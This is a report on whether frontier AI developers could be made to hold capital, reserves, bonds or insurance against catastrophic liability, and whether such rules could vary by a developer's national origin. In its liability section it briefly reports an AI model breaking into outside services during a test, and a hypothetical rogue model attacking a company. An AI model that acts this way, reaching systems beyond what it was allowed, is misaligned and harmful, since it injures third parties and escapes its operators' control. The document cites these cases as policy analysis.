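# Financial capital and reserve requirements for frontier AI developers, and whether they could differ by national origin

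## Frontier developers, liability and the forms of financial security

Under a financial responsibility requirement, a firm must prove it can pay for harm before it may carry on an activity. American law imposes such rules on landfills, oil tankers, offshore rigs, nuclear power stations and mines. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001) reviews these rules and traces compulsory car insurance and minimum capital for banks to the same motives. No such rule in the United States covers the companies that build the most capable AI models. Whether governments could write one, and make it stricter for developers from some countries, depends first on what these companies would owe and what counts as being able to pay.

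Suppose attackers use an AI model to shut down a region's power grid, causing $100 billion in damage. A court holds the model's developer liable for all of it, but the developer can pay only $10 billion. The people and businesses harmed, or taxpayers, bear the other $90 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay all the damages it owes.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares AI risks with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and concludes that no AI firm could pay for a disaster on that scale by itself. The biggest developers can afford many smaller liabilities, but a major incident could exceed their resources, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

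### Who the frontier developers are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Three American companies lead: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as American firms with serious models. China has dozens of model makers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large groups with other businesses, DeepSeek began as a side project of a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and the food-delivery company Meituan released a strong model in June 2026. A rule based on developers' finances would apply to a different kind of company in almost every case.

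Europe's main entrant is Mistral, of France. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored its Large 4 model at 38, the best result for a model from outside the United States and China, but *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) put it behind models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that by November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis changed its method around then, so the October and November scores may not be comparable. On a strict reading, then, the frontier is American, but legislators usually define it by the computing power used in training plus revenue or spending, and that definition could include several Chinese firms.

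### What a developer owes, and who stands behind it

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Under negligence, the usual standard in American law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts apply strict liability to activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with dynamite.

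Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity subject to strict liability. His example is an OpenAI model that broke into at least four outside services during a test with few safeguards. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the evidence a victim would need to prove negligence, about design and safety choices, is inaccessible inside the developer's laboratory. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also favours strict liability, but only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents and with a cap on the amount. The choice of liability rule matters for financial security because even a large fund does not help a victim who cannot establish that the developer owes anything.

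Much of the danger also falls on third parties, who are neither customers nor contract partners of the firm. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, gives the example of a rogue model that attacks a company that never used it. Unlike a customer, that company could not walk away from an unsafe supplier or bargain for compensation in advance.

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so the victims in the opening example cannot pursue the owners for the missing $90 billion. An opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams describes limited liability as a privilege the state grants on the premise that regulation, insurance or some other source of compensation will deal with the harm a firm does to others. Limited liability also protects companies that own other companies. If a rich group trains its models in a thinly funded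 subsidiary, victims ordinarily cannot reach the group's wealth, because the group is only a shareholder.

### Why capital is not a pile of cash

Capital is the amount by which a firm's assets exceed its debts, and a capital requirement sets a minimum for that amount. A firm's capital may have little to do with how much cash it holds, as the balance sheet of a hypothetical developer shows.

| Item | $ billion |
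| --- | --- |
| Cash | 12 |
| Data centres and chips | 50 |
| Software, patents and other intangible assets | 18 |
| Debts | −40 |
| Capital | 40 |

This company, the developer from the opening example, has $40 billion of capital and would meet a requirement of that amount. Suppose the $100 billion judgment then bankrupts it, and its data centres, sold in a hurry, fetch $20 billion. The lenders hold a mortgage over the data centres, so they take all of that money and are still owed $20 billion. If nobody will pay for the software, $12 billion of cash remains to cover $120 billion of claims, of which the victims have $100 billion and the lenders $20 billion. Boyd notes that environmental claims generally get no priority over those of other creditors in American bankruptcies. If AI claims rank the same way, the remaining claims are paid at ten cents on the dollar, and the victims collect $10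 billion.

Capital still does something. Had shareholders put up the $40 billion that the lenders supplied, the same assets would have yielded the victims $32 billion, because nobody else would have been in the queue. But the result depends heavily on what the assets would fetch, and here AI start-ups look weak. Most of their assets are intangible or consist of the skill of their staff, as Trout observes, and in California, where many of those people work, a contract cannot stop them from leaving for a competitor. (A buyer willing to pay well for the model itself would improve the sum.)

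Regulators who accept a firm's own finances as proof have tried to allow for this. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets owners of hazardous-waste sites pass a financial test instead of buying cover. One version, described in EPA's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities*, requires a firm to have an investment-grade credit rating and file new figures every year. Its tangible net worth, which excludes assets such as software and patents, must exceed $10 million and be at least six times the expected closure costs. But such tests measure wealth that can disappear between filings. American coal companies long backed their duty to restore mined land with only their own promise, known as self-bonding. After the bankruptcies of Peabody, Alpha and Arch, Malone and Winslow (2018) concluded in *Financial Assurance* that self-bonding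 no longer worked.

### Money outside the developer's control

The other forms of security place the money, or the duty to pay, somewhere the developer's creditors cannot easily get at it.

| Form | Who holds the money | When a regulator or victim can reach it | If the developer goes bankrupt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | The developer, mixed with its other assets | After a judgment or settlement | Creditors share what is left |
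| Reserve in trust | An independent trustee | When the conditions in the trust agreement arise | The fund survives, as far as the developer has filled it |
| Cash deposit | A bank, in an account assigned to the regulator | On default | The deposit survives |
| Letter of credit | A bank, which pays from its own funds | Almost at once, on the regulator's demand | The bank still owes |
| Surety bond | A surety company | On default | The surety still owes |
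| Liability insurance | An insurer | When a claim fits the policy, up to its limit | The insurer still owes, if the policy is in force |
| Parent guarantee | The parent, in its general funds | When the subsidiary fails to pay | Good for as long as the parent is solvent |

A reserve consists of assets that a firm has set aside to meet a stated kind of claim and may not use for anything else. Accountants also use the word for a book entry that estimates a future cost, but that entry has no money behind it and protects nobody in a bankruptcy. The strong version of a reserve is a trust fund with an outside trustee and the regulator as sole beneficiary. Boyd warns that firms usually pay in over several years, so the fund may not be full when an accident happens, and that some programmes let the firm keep custody of the money.

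A bond is a third party's promise, or a deposit, that pays out if the firm fails to meet an obligation. With a surety bond, the promise comes from a specialist company, often an insurer. A letter of credit serves a similar purpose, and EPA's *RCRA Subtitle C Financial Assurance Instrument Fact Sheet* (2015) describes it as substituting the bank's credit for the company's. A regulator can get the money quickly, because it can draw on the letter first and leave the company to prove afterwards that it owed nothing. The company must usually repay the bank, so it bears the cost of an accident for as long as it is solvent.

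With liability insurance, by contrast, the insurer takes a premium and bears the loss itself. How much protection this gives depends on the policy's wording. If an attack happened in 2027 and the victims sued in 2030, an "occurrence" policy from 2027 would respond because the attack happened during its term, but a "claims-made" policy from 2027 would not, because the claim came too late. The policies that AI developers hold now almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, according to Trout, which would leave the power-grid example without cover. Limits are also small compared with the possible losses. The reinsurer Munich Re sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to prospective investors that even the whole insurance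 industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

A parent guarantee removes part of the protection that limited liability gives a parent company, since the parent agrees to pay what its subsidiary cannot. It costs the group almost nothing to give, but its weakness is that parent and subsidiary tend to get into financial trouble together. A captive, an insurance company that a firm sets up to insure itself, has the same weakness. Boyd thinks captives are unsuitable as proof of ability to pay because they are weakest when the parent fails.

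Outside providers of financial security can also fail. In 2000 the US Treasury removed Frontier Insurance Company from its list of approved bond issuers. Frontier Insurance provided about half the security for Safety-Kleen, a waste company that ran about 30% of American waste-management facilities and was itself bankrupt. Safety-Kleen missed three deadlines to find a replacement. EPA's only serious threat was to close the sites, but that would have cut off income that might have paid for the cleanup.

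### Compensation and care

Financial security is meant to compensate victims and to make firms more careful by having them bear the cost of the accidents they cause. Friedman calls the corresponding failures undercompensation and underdeterrence, and both result when a firm cannot pay a court judgment against it. Financial security does not always achieve both aims.

State funds for leaking petrol tanks are the clearest case of compensation without prevention. Many American states financed such funds with fuel taxes. The money went to clean-ups, but a careless station owner paid the same tax as a careful one, so the funds gave owners no reason to prevent leaks. Private insurance can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm, because a firm that has passed its losses to an insurer has less to fear from an accident. This effect is known as moral hazard, and Trout argues that insurance reduces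 harm only where the insurer's efforts to limit risk outweigh it. Insurers can set premiums by risk, leave part of each loss with the client, inspect, and refuse cover. It is unclear whether they would do this well for AI.

Capital, by contrast, does more to deter harm than to compensate victims. The hypothetical developer's shareholders had $40 billion to lose, which gave them a strong reason to take care, but the victims received only $10 billion. Weil goes further and proposes punitive damages for near misses, where there may be hardly anyone to compensate and the only purpose is deterrence.

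For some harms, financial security achieves neither aim. The Common Dreams piece objects that insurance, bonds, capital and compensation funds all assume that money can repair the harm afterwards. For a catastrophe, it argues, the only thing that works is control beforehand, through licences and the power to halt an activity. Weil largely accepts that money cannot repair a catastrophe and designs his proposal for the harm that private capital can pay for. He replies that security against model theft, containment during tests and close monitoring of AI agents reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. That seems right for accidents like OpenAI's, but it is less obvious for dangers that produce no small losses first, since insurers would have nothing to learn from.

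### Which country a developer belongs to

A rule that varies by national origin needs a test of origin, and different tests can assign different nationalities to the same company, such as a developer whose structure is spread across several countries.

- By incorporation it is Caymanian, because its founders registered it in the Cayman Islands.
- By headquarters it is Singaporean, because its managers work there.
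- By ownership it is American, because American funds hold most of the shares.
- By control it is Chinese, because the founders live under Chinese law and keep the deciding votes.
- By place of training it is Malaysian, because it rents its computing power there.
- By place of service it is German, because its customers are in Germany.

Parts of the imagined company's structure are common. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented capacity to Chinese developers for some time, and the best-known dispute over ownership and control concerns TikTok, whose parent is ByteDance. Drafters of laws try to account for such structures. For example, the definitions in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House of Representatives bill, cover companies that another firm controls through an intermediary. A developer's home jurisdiction is the country whose law and government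 ultimately control it, which for the imagined company is China.

Once a government has settled on a test, it can treat foreign developers in four ways. Say that it wants security of $10 billion.

1. **Same rule for all.** Every developer that serves the country's users shows $10 billion, wherever it comes from. American rules on oil spills apply to foreign-flag ships on this footing.
2. **Same amount, held locally.** Every developer shows $10 billion, but only money within the country's reach counts. EPA's financial test has this character: 90% of the firm's assets must be in the United States, or else assets there worth at least six times the expected costs. EPA also refuses offshore insurers.
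3. **More security unless the home country's rules are equivalent.** A foreign developer shows, say, $15 billion, unless officials have made an equivalence determination, a formal finding that regulation in its home jurisdiction is good enough for its firms to count as domestic ones.
4. **Special rules for listed countries.** Developers whose home jurisdiction is on a list show more than others, or may not operate at all, whatever their own record.

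Trade agreements often contain a duty of national treatment, which forbids a government to treat foreign suppliers worse than comparable domestic ones. A list of countries is much harder to reconcile with that duty than a uniform rule. A foreign developer's options also depend on the type of rule. It can meet a local-holding rule by moving money, but an equivalence determination depends on what its own government does, and a developer from a listed country can escape the restriction only by coming under the control of another country.

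## Why a minimum-asset rule might make developers more careful

A developer that can pay only $10 billion loses no more in a $100 billion disaster than in a $10 billion one. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), which set out the standard model of this problem, gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million of assets that considers building a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Because bankruptcy caps its losses, the company may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on running it safely. A minimum-asset rule, which bars firms below a set level of wealth from an activity, affects the decision to build more directly than the spending on safety.

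### What a developer stands to lose

In the model a firm chooses how much care to take, x, measured in money. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, and each further dollar of care reduces it by less. An accident does harm h, and the firm has assets y. For society as a whole, the best level of care is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

Under strict liability the firm owes h after an accident but cannot pay more than y, so it minimises

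x + p(x)min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is whichever of the two is smaller. A firm with more assets than the harm it could cause faces the same sum as society.

Suppose the $100 billion attack on the power grid has a 1% chance of happening. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can pay only $10 billion, so its expected liability is $100 million. Better security would cost $300 million and halve the probability. This would save society $500 million in expected harm, so the security is worth buying, but it would save the developer only $50 million, so the developer does not buy it. The developer would need $60 billion at stake to break even on the purchase. Where care can be increased in small steps, a developer that can pay only a tenth of the harm stops spending when one more dollar would still prevent about ten dollars of expected harm.

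The same problem distorts the decision to operate. A developer that would earn $400 million from a project and expects $100 million in liability has reason to go ahead, even though the project's expected harm is $1 billion.

Under negligence, a firm that takes the care a court expects owes nothing. If courts expected the $300 million of security, buying it would remove all of the developer's expected liability instead of half, so the developer would find it worthwhile with $30 billion at stake rather than $60 billion. Shavell concluded that negligence gives poorly funded firms a stronger incentive to take care. But a careful developer would then ignore the remaining $500 million of expected harm when deciding whether to operate. Shavell's result also assumes that victims can prove a lack of care, which the Future of Life Institute doubts. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for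 AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if their cost of insuring against injury rose by more than the safety benefit was worth.

### What a minimum does, and to whom

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) added the minimum-asset rule to the model. In the model, the government can see what a firm owns, but not how careful it is or how much it would gain from the activity. The rule helps because the poorest firms would take the least care and be the most willing to operate when they should not.

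A firm with no assets has nothing to lose, so it takes no care and operates whenever it stands to gain. Letting all such firms operate brings society their average gain, E(g), minus the expected harm without care, p(0)h. A positive minimum is therefore an improvement if and only if E(g) is less than p(0)h. In the power-grid example, p(0)h is $1 billion. A successful frontier model could well be worth more than that, in which case the best minimum would be zero. If the damage were on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, $16 trillion, the same 1% chance would give an expected harm of $160 billion, and the case for a minimum would be much stronger. A developer's profit may also overstate the gain to society, since some of it comes from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival.

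In this model, the best minimum is always below the full harm. A developer with $99 billion that could cause $100 billion in harm bears 99% of the expected harm, so its decisions are nearly right, and society loses almost nothing by admitting it, even when it should have stayed out. A minimum of $100 billion would exclude it even if its project were worth many times the risk.

In Shavell's model, a minimum-asset rule doesn't make any developer more careful. Developers that meet the minimum have the same assets as before and take the same care. Accidents become rarer because the least careful firms have closed. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, modelled firms whose owners can put in more money, and in that model a minimum equity requirement does change behaviour. For example, a minimum of $80 billion would close the hypothetical developer in Shavell's model. In Pitchford's,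 its owners could add $70 billion to meet the minimum. Spending $300 million on security would then save them $400 million, so they would do it.

Pitchford found that making lenders liable could make accidents more frequent, because lenders would charge more for their loans and so leave the firm with less to lose. Partial lender liability and an equivalent minimum equity requirement did best.

Developers that can raise tens of billions of dollars resemble Pitchford's firms more than Shavell's. But Pitchford's result requires a close link between the investors who supply the new money and the people who decide how much to spend on safety, and these are often different people.

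### The barrier to entry

The rule can keep out firms that ought to operate. A developer with $10 billion and a project worth $3 billion would leave society $2 billion better off even if it took no care, but an $80 billion minimum would stop it. *Minimum Asset Requirements* (Shavell, 2002) shows that the rule also reduces output and raises prices. Its model assumes many small competitors, so it leaves out the further damage that a rule might do in a market with a handful of large ones. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) expects a similar effect if insurers exclude AI catastrophes, because the largest groups would insure themselves through captives, as Google and Microsoft already do, while smaller competitors paid very high premiums or went without cover.

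How seriously a minimum-asset rule would threaten efficient small developers depends on how easily they can raise money. Shavell points out that an efficient firm can stay in the market if it finds more investors, and that this is a reason to set a higher minimum than his basic model supports.

Trout gives a reason to think fewer developers might be safer. If several developers each decide separately whether a powerful system is safe to release, the chance that at least one of them is wrong rises with the number of developers, even if all of them mean well. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A minimum-asset rule would reduce the number of developers, but it would select them by wealth, which is at best a rough guide to judgement.

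### Customers, strangers and the size of the accident

Shavell's 2002 paper limits the case for the rule to harm done to strangers. If the $100 billion of harm fell on the developer's own customers, they would know that it could pay only $10 billion, so they would expect to lose $900 million and would pay that much less for the product. Halving the probability of the harm would cut this discount by $450 million and the developer's expected liability by $50 million. The developer would therefore get the full $500 million benefit and buy the security without any rule.

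Customers who cannot see how risky a product is will not reward care in this way, so the developer takes too little care. A minimum-asset rule still does harm in the model, because customers who know that a firm is poor expect it to be careless and buy only when the product is worth the risk. The rule can therefore only block purchases that were worth making. Firms in the model disclose their assets voluntarily, because the richest of the firms that stay silent could always get a better price by disclosing. People often defend asset rules as a way to guarantee compensation for customers. Shavell replies that courts are an expensive way to provide it, and cites a survey in which American victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

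By this reasoning, a minimum-asset requirement for AI developers should reflect harm to third parties, not losses that customers can price into a contract. The distinction will sometimes be hard to apply. For example, a hospital that buys an AI system is a customer, but its patients are third parties.

The discussion so far covers care that changes the chance of an accident, but other precautions, such as an emergency shutdown, change how bad it gets. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked the model for these precautions and found that firms above a certain level of assets take proper care, while those below it take none.

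Suppose that the chance of the attack is fixed at 1%, and that $300 million of emergency controls would cut the damage from $100 billion to $20 billion. A developer that buys the controls expects to spend $300 million on them and $200 million on liability, for a total of $500 million. A developer that doesn't expects to lose 1% of its assets. Skipping the controls is therefore cheaper for any developer with less than $50 billion, even one with $40 billion, which could pay for $20 billion of damage twice over. A $20 billion minimum would cover the damage that remains with the controls in place, but it would admit developers that don't buy them. If even the richest of these careless developers gain less on average than the expected harm they do, the best minimum is $50 billion, which excludes them all. In Shavell's model, by contrast, the best minimum always admits some firms that could not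 pay in full.

### Insurance instead of assets

Most real requirements let a firm buy insurance to make up what it lacks in assets. Suppose the developer must show $100 billion in cover and assets combined. It buys about $91 billion of cover for a fair premium of about $0.9 billion, which leaves it with $9.1 billion of its own. It now bears the whole $1 billion of expected harm, mostly through the premium, so it abandons the $400 million project. It would not have bought this policy voluntarily. As Shavell observed in 1986, a firm that cannot pay for an accident gains little from insuring the part of the loss it would never have paid, which here is nine-tenths.

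Insurance also makes it easier to enter the market, because a developer needs roughly $1 billion for the premium instead of $100 billion of assets. How insurance affects a developer's care depends on whether the insurer can see what the developer does and adjust the premium accordingly.

| The developer's position | Expected saving from the $300 million of security | Does it buy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
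| $10 billion of its own | $50 million | No |
| $10 billion plus insurance, insurer cannot see care | About $45 million | No |
| $10 billion plus insurance, insurer can see care | $500 million | Yes |
| $80 billion of its own | $400 million | Yes |

Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement beats the best asset requirement. When they cannot, careful and careless firms pay the same premium, and paying it leaves a firm with slightly less to lose, which can tip a close decision. In one of Shavell's examples, a firm with assets of 50 can spend 2.49 to cut the chance of a harm of 100 from 15% to 10%. Uninsured, the firm takes care because doing so cuts its expected loss by 2.5. If it must buy enough cover to reach about 87, the premium leaves it with about 46, so care saves it only 2.3 and it stops taking care. Either kind of requirement may therefore be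 better when insurers cannot observe care. The asset requirement tends to be better where care matters most, and the insurance requirement where the main problem is that too many firms operate.

### Whether insurers can see care

Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law scholar, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, think insurers will be almost unable to judge the risks of AI. Their 2025 paper, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, bases this on the history of cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help that market grow, hoping insurers would reward good security with lower premiums. But insurers mostly relied on questionnaires to assess security. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication and still have old accounts without it. Most insurers eventually set premiums by revenue and industry,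 so better security earned no discount.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that an unforeseen surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. After an attack, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case it helped a plaintiff. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers because companies need not report most incidents, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and many businesses depend on the same few models, so one failure could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's clients. They would rather have governments require incident reports, audits and tests in advance.

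The most direct reply comes from Trout, who works for a company that insures AI. He argues that even a crude premium discourages firms from doing too much of something dangerous, because it rises with the scale of their activity. Shavell's model predicts this benefit when insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is. Trout also thinks insurers can learn to observe this. Cyber insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic controls, and testers can cheaply attack an AI model to find its weaknesses, which nobody could do to a nuclear reactor. Insurers still priced reactor risk well. In the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000.

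The reactor figures are good evidence that insurers can price a new danger with little data, but weaker evidence that they can tell a careful operator from a careless one, which the incentive requires. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), cyber insurers gave better security advice as incidents accumulated, but past AI losses will often be a poor guide to the most important future ones.

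Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should do more than fill gaps until regulation arrives. Insurance cannot replace liability. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) point out, a company with no liability to insure will not bear the cost of its risks through premiums.

Schwarcz and Wolff's objection is weaker against an asset rule, which works through what shareholders could lose and doesn't require an outsider to observe care. But the regulator who sets the minimum also lacks data. Shavell assumes that the government knows the harm, its probability at each level of care, and how gains and assets vary across firms. No government knows these things for frontier AI, so Shavell's model can show the direction of a rule's effect but not how high the minimum should be.

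### How well frontier developers fit the model

Trout once treated judgment-proofness as the main distortion in the AI industry but has since changed his mind. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times, or even $80 billion. Both companies are in a race that their leaders think is enormously important, and a start-up that falls behind may fail long before any disaster happens. The developer most willing to race is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. If a company is important enough for the government to rescue, it has less to lose than the assets on its balance sheet.

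This is a thought experiment about two people, but evidence from other industries supports the model. According to Trout, studies of environmental liability, including work on drilling companies, found strong signs that firms with little to lose take less care, and that compulsory insurance can help. Drilling accidents are common enough to count, though, and AI disasters may not be.

His point about underestimated danger is harder to answer. Suppose the developer's managers think the chance of the power-grid attack is 0.1% when it is really 1%, and expect the security to halve it to 0.05%. Even with the full $100 billion at stake, they would expect to save only $50 million and would refuse to spend $300 million. An insurer that believed the true figure, and could verify the security, would offer them $500 million off the premium. An asset rule leaves the developer to estimate the risk, so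 it does little about founders who underestimate the chance of disaster.

In the formula, y is what a court can seize, which may be much less than what a developer owns. A developer with $80 billion abroad and $2 billion within reach of the victims' courts will take only as much care as a firm with $2 billion, unless a court in its home jurisdiction would enforce the judgment. This is the only part of the model that gives a government some reason to treat foreign developers differently, and that reason depends on where the assets are. The same problem would arise with a domestic company that moved its assets offshore, but not with a foreign one that kept $80 billion in the country.

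No feasible minimum can fully restore the incentive to prevent very large harms. Once h exceeds y, a larger h does not change what the firm stands to lose. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a company already facing ruin has no financial reason to care about further damage. A developer with $80 billion at stake would bear half a percent of a $16 trillion loss, so it would stop spending on care while another dollar could still prevent $200 of expected harm. A $10 billion developer would stop even earlier, at $1,600, but the larger developer would still take far less care than society needs. Pooling would help somewhat. Under Friedman's proposal, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) likens to the state associations that stand behind failed insurers, all frontier developers would share liability for whatever one of them could not pay, giving them a reason to watch each other.

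If AI wipes out humanity, nobody will be left to sue, as Levine (2025) remarks in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, so any payment meant to influence a developer must come before the disaster. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay the government a fee in advance, based on risk estimates from a survey of experts, including the developers themselves. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages for near misses, which would likewise make developers pay before a catastrophe that no one could compensate. A minimum-asset rule would support this approach, since punitive damages deter only developers that can pay them. But Weil accepts that punitive damages would work poorly if developers expected few small incidents before a large one, and he is not sure that any politically viable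 policy would do much about that kind of risk.

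## What the accounts of frontier developers show they could pay

In Shavell's model, how much care a firm takes depends on y, the assets a court could seize from it. Outsiders can work out y for only a few frontier developers. Google's parent, Alphabet, has published audited accounts for years, and Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI shows figures to its investors, and newspapers report some of them. DeepSeek publishes no accounts.

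### Anthropic's books

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of total assets of $147.4 billion, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports. Only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The hypothetical developer with $12 billion of cash and $50 billion of data centres is therefore a poor likeness of Anthropic, which has mostly rented its computing power and kept nearly nine-tenths of its assets in liquid form. (These are half-year figures. In an American prospectus, auditors normally give an opinion only on the annual ones.)

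The same prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Running the business accounted for only $693 million of the loss, while a charge on convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains, they become more valuable to the lenders when the company's valuation rises. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the company.

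Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion in this form and leaves the money in the bank. Its valuation then rises fivefold, so the lenders could claim shares worth $50 billion. The developer reports a debt of $50 billion and capital of minus $40 billion. When the lenders take their shares, the debt disappears and capital rises to $10 billion. The bank balance is $10 billion throughout. Neither capital figure quite shows what would be available to a victim who sues before the lenders take their shares, because in a bankruptcy the lenders would normally claim the $10 billion they lent, not $50 billion.

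Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June and accumulated losses of $132.9 billion, according to prospectus figures quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi. Subtracting the losses leaves about $8 billion of capital. But $113.2 billion of the losses came from revaluing convertible notes, so Anthropic's ordinary losses were only about $20 billion. If every note counted as shares, its capital would have been about $120 billion. Whether Anthropic met a $50 billion capital requirement could therefore have depended on how the regulator treated the notes.

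Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each in November, which brought in about $79 billion before fees. Nvidia, Google, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and others invested another $26 billion privately, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. If Anthropic had spent little of its June money by then, it had well over $200 billion.

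### Promises to buy computing power

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than that. Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus in September and reported at least $518 billion of planned spending over a decade with six partners (CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, 2026).

| Partner | Amount, $ billion | Can Anthropic get out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | Largely not |
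| Google | 111.1 | No, it pays for any shortfall |
| Amazon | 110.0 | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | up to 84.5 | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract |
| AMD | over 20 | Terms not reported |

The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts come to $414 billion, the 80% of the total that Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that by November the total in the amended prospectus had grown to $895.4 billion, plus $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without a fixed price. About half of the fixed commitments fall due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

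Very little of this appears as debt on a balance sheet. Under US GAAP, IFRS and Chinese accounting standards, a promise to buy cloud services next year is not a liability, because the seller has not supplied anything yet. A lease becomes a liability when the lessor hands over the equipment. A capital requirement based on the balance sheet would therefore miss most of the commitments. Investors could find them only in a separate table, which Anthropic left blank in its first confidential filing, in five amendments and in the public version of October. It supplied the numbers on 2 November, about two weeks before the sale.

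The commitments could reduce what victims collect, because a supplier whose contract is broken can claim damages in a bankruptcy. A developer might have $230 billion of cash and $414 billion of non-cancellable contracts when a court orders it to pay $100 billion for the attack on the power grid, its customers leave, and it fails. If the suppliers can rent out the unused capacity and recover half of what they were owed, they still claim $207 billion. Claims then total $307 billion, and the victims get about $75 billion. If nobody wants the capacity, claims total $514 billion and the victims get about $45 billion. The lower figure is plausible because a disaster bad enough to ruin a leading AI company might also frighten off the other companies that would have rented the capacity.

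Long contracts may also affect how carefully a developer behaves. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that non-cancellable spending gives Anthropic a strong reason to oppose any pause, even one that its own safety researchers recommend. It calls for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, to make the company disclose whether its computing contracts allow a safety pause without penalty. The worry seems sound, because care in Shavell's model costs money when it is taken, and a pause under these contracts would cost the rent on idle machines as well as the lost sales.

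### Revenue and valuation

News reports usually compare developers by annualised revenue, which projects a recent period's revenue over a full year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports that this method gave $81 billion on 31 October 2026. Anthropic's actual revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. The projection may well prove too low for a company growing this fast, but a court could not collect revenue that the company has not yet earned.

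Sales through partners can make developers' revenue hard to compare. Suppose a customer buys $100 of access to a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20 and passes on $80. A developer that books the sale gross reports revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, while one that books it net reports revenue of $80. Both receive the same cash and make the same profit. US GAAP and IFRS apply essentially the same test, whether the developer controls the service before the customer gets it, so developers with different contracts can correctly report different revenue.

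Anthropic reports revenue before subtracting the fees it pays cloud partners. It counts those fees under sales and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Cloud partners brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and its fees to them rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). If it had subtracted the fees from revenue, its half-year revenue would have been about a sixth lower.

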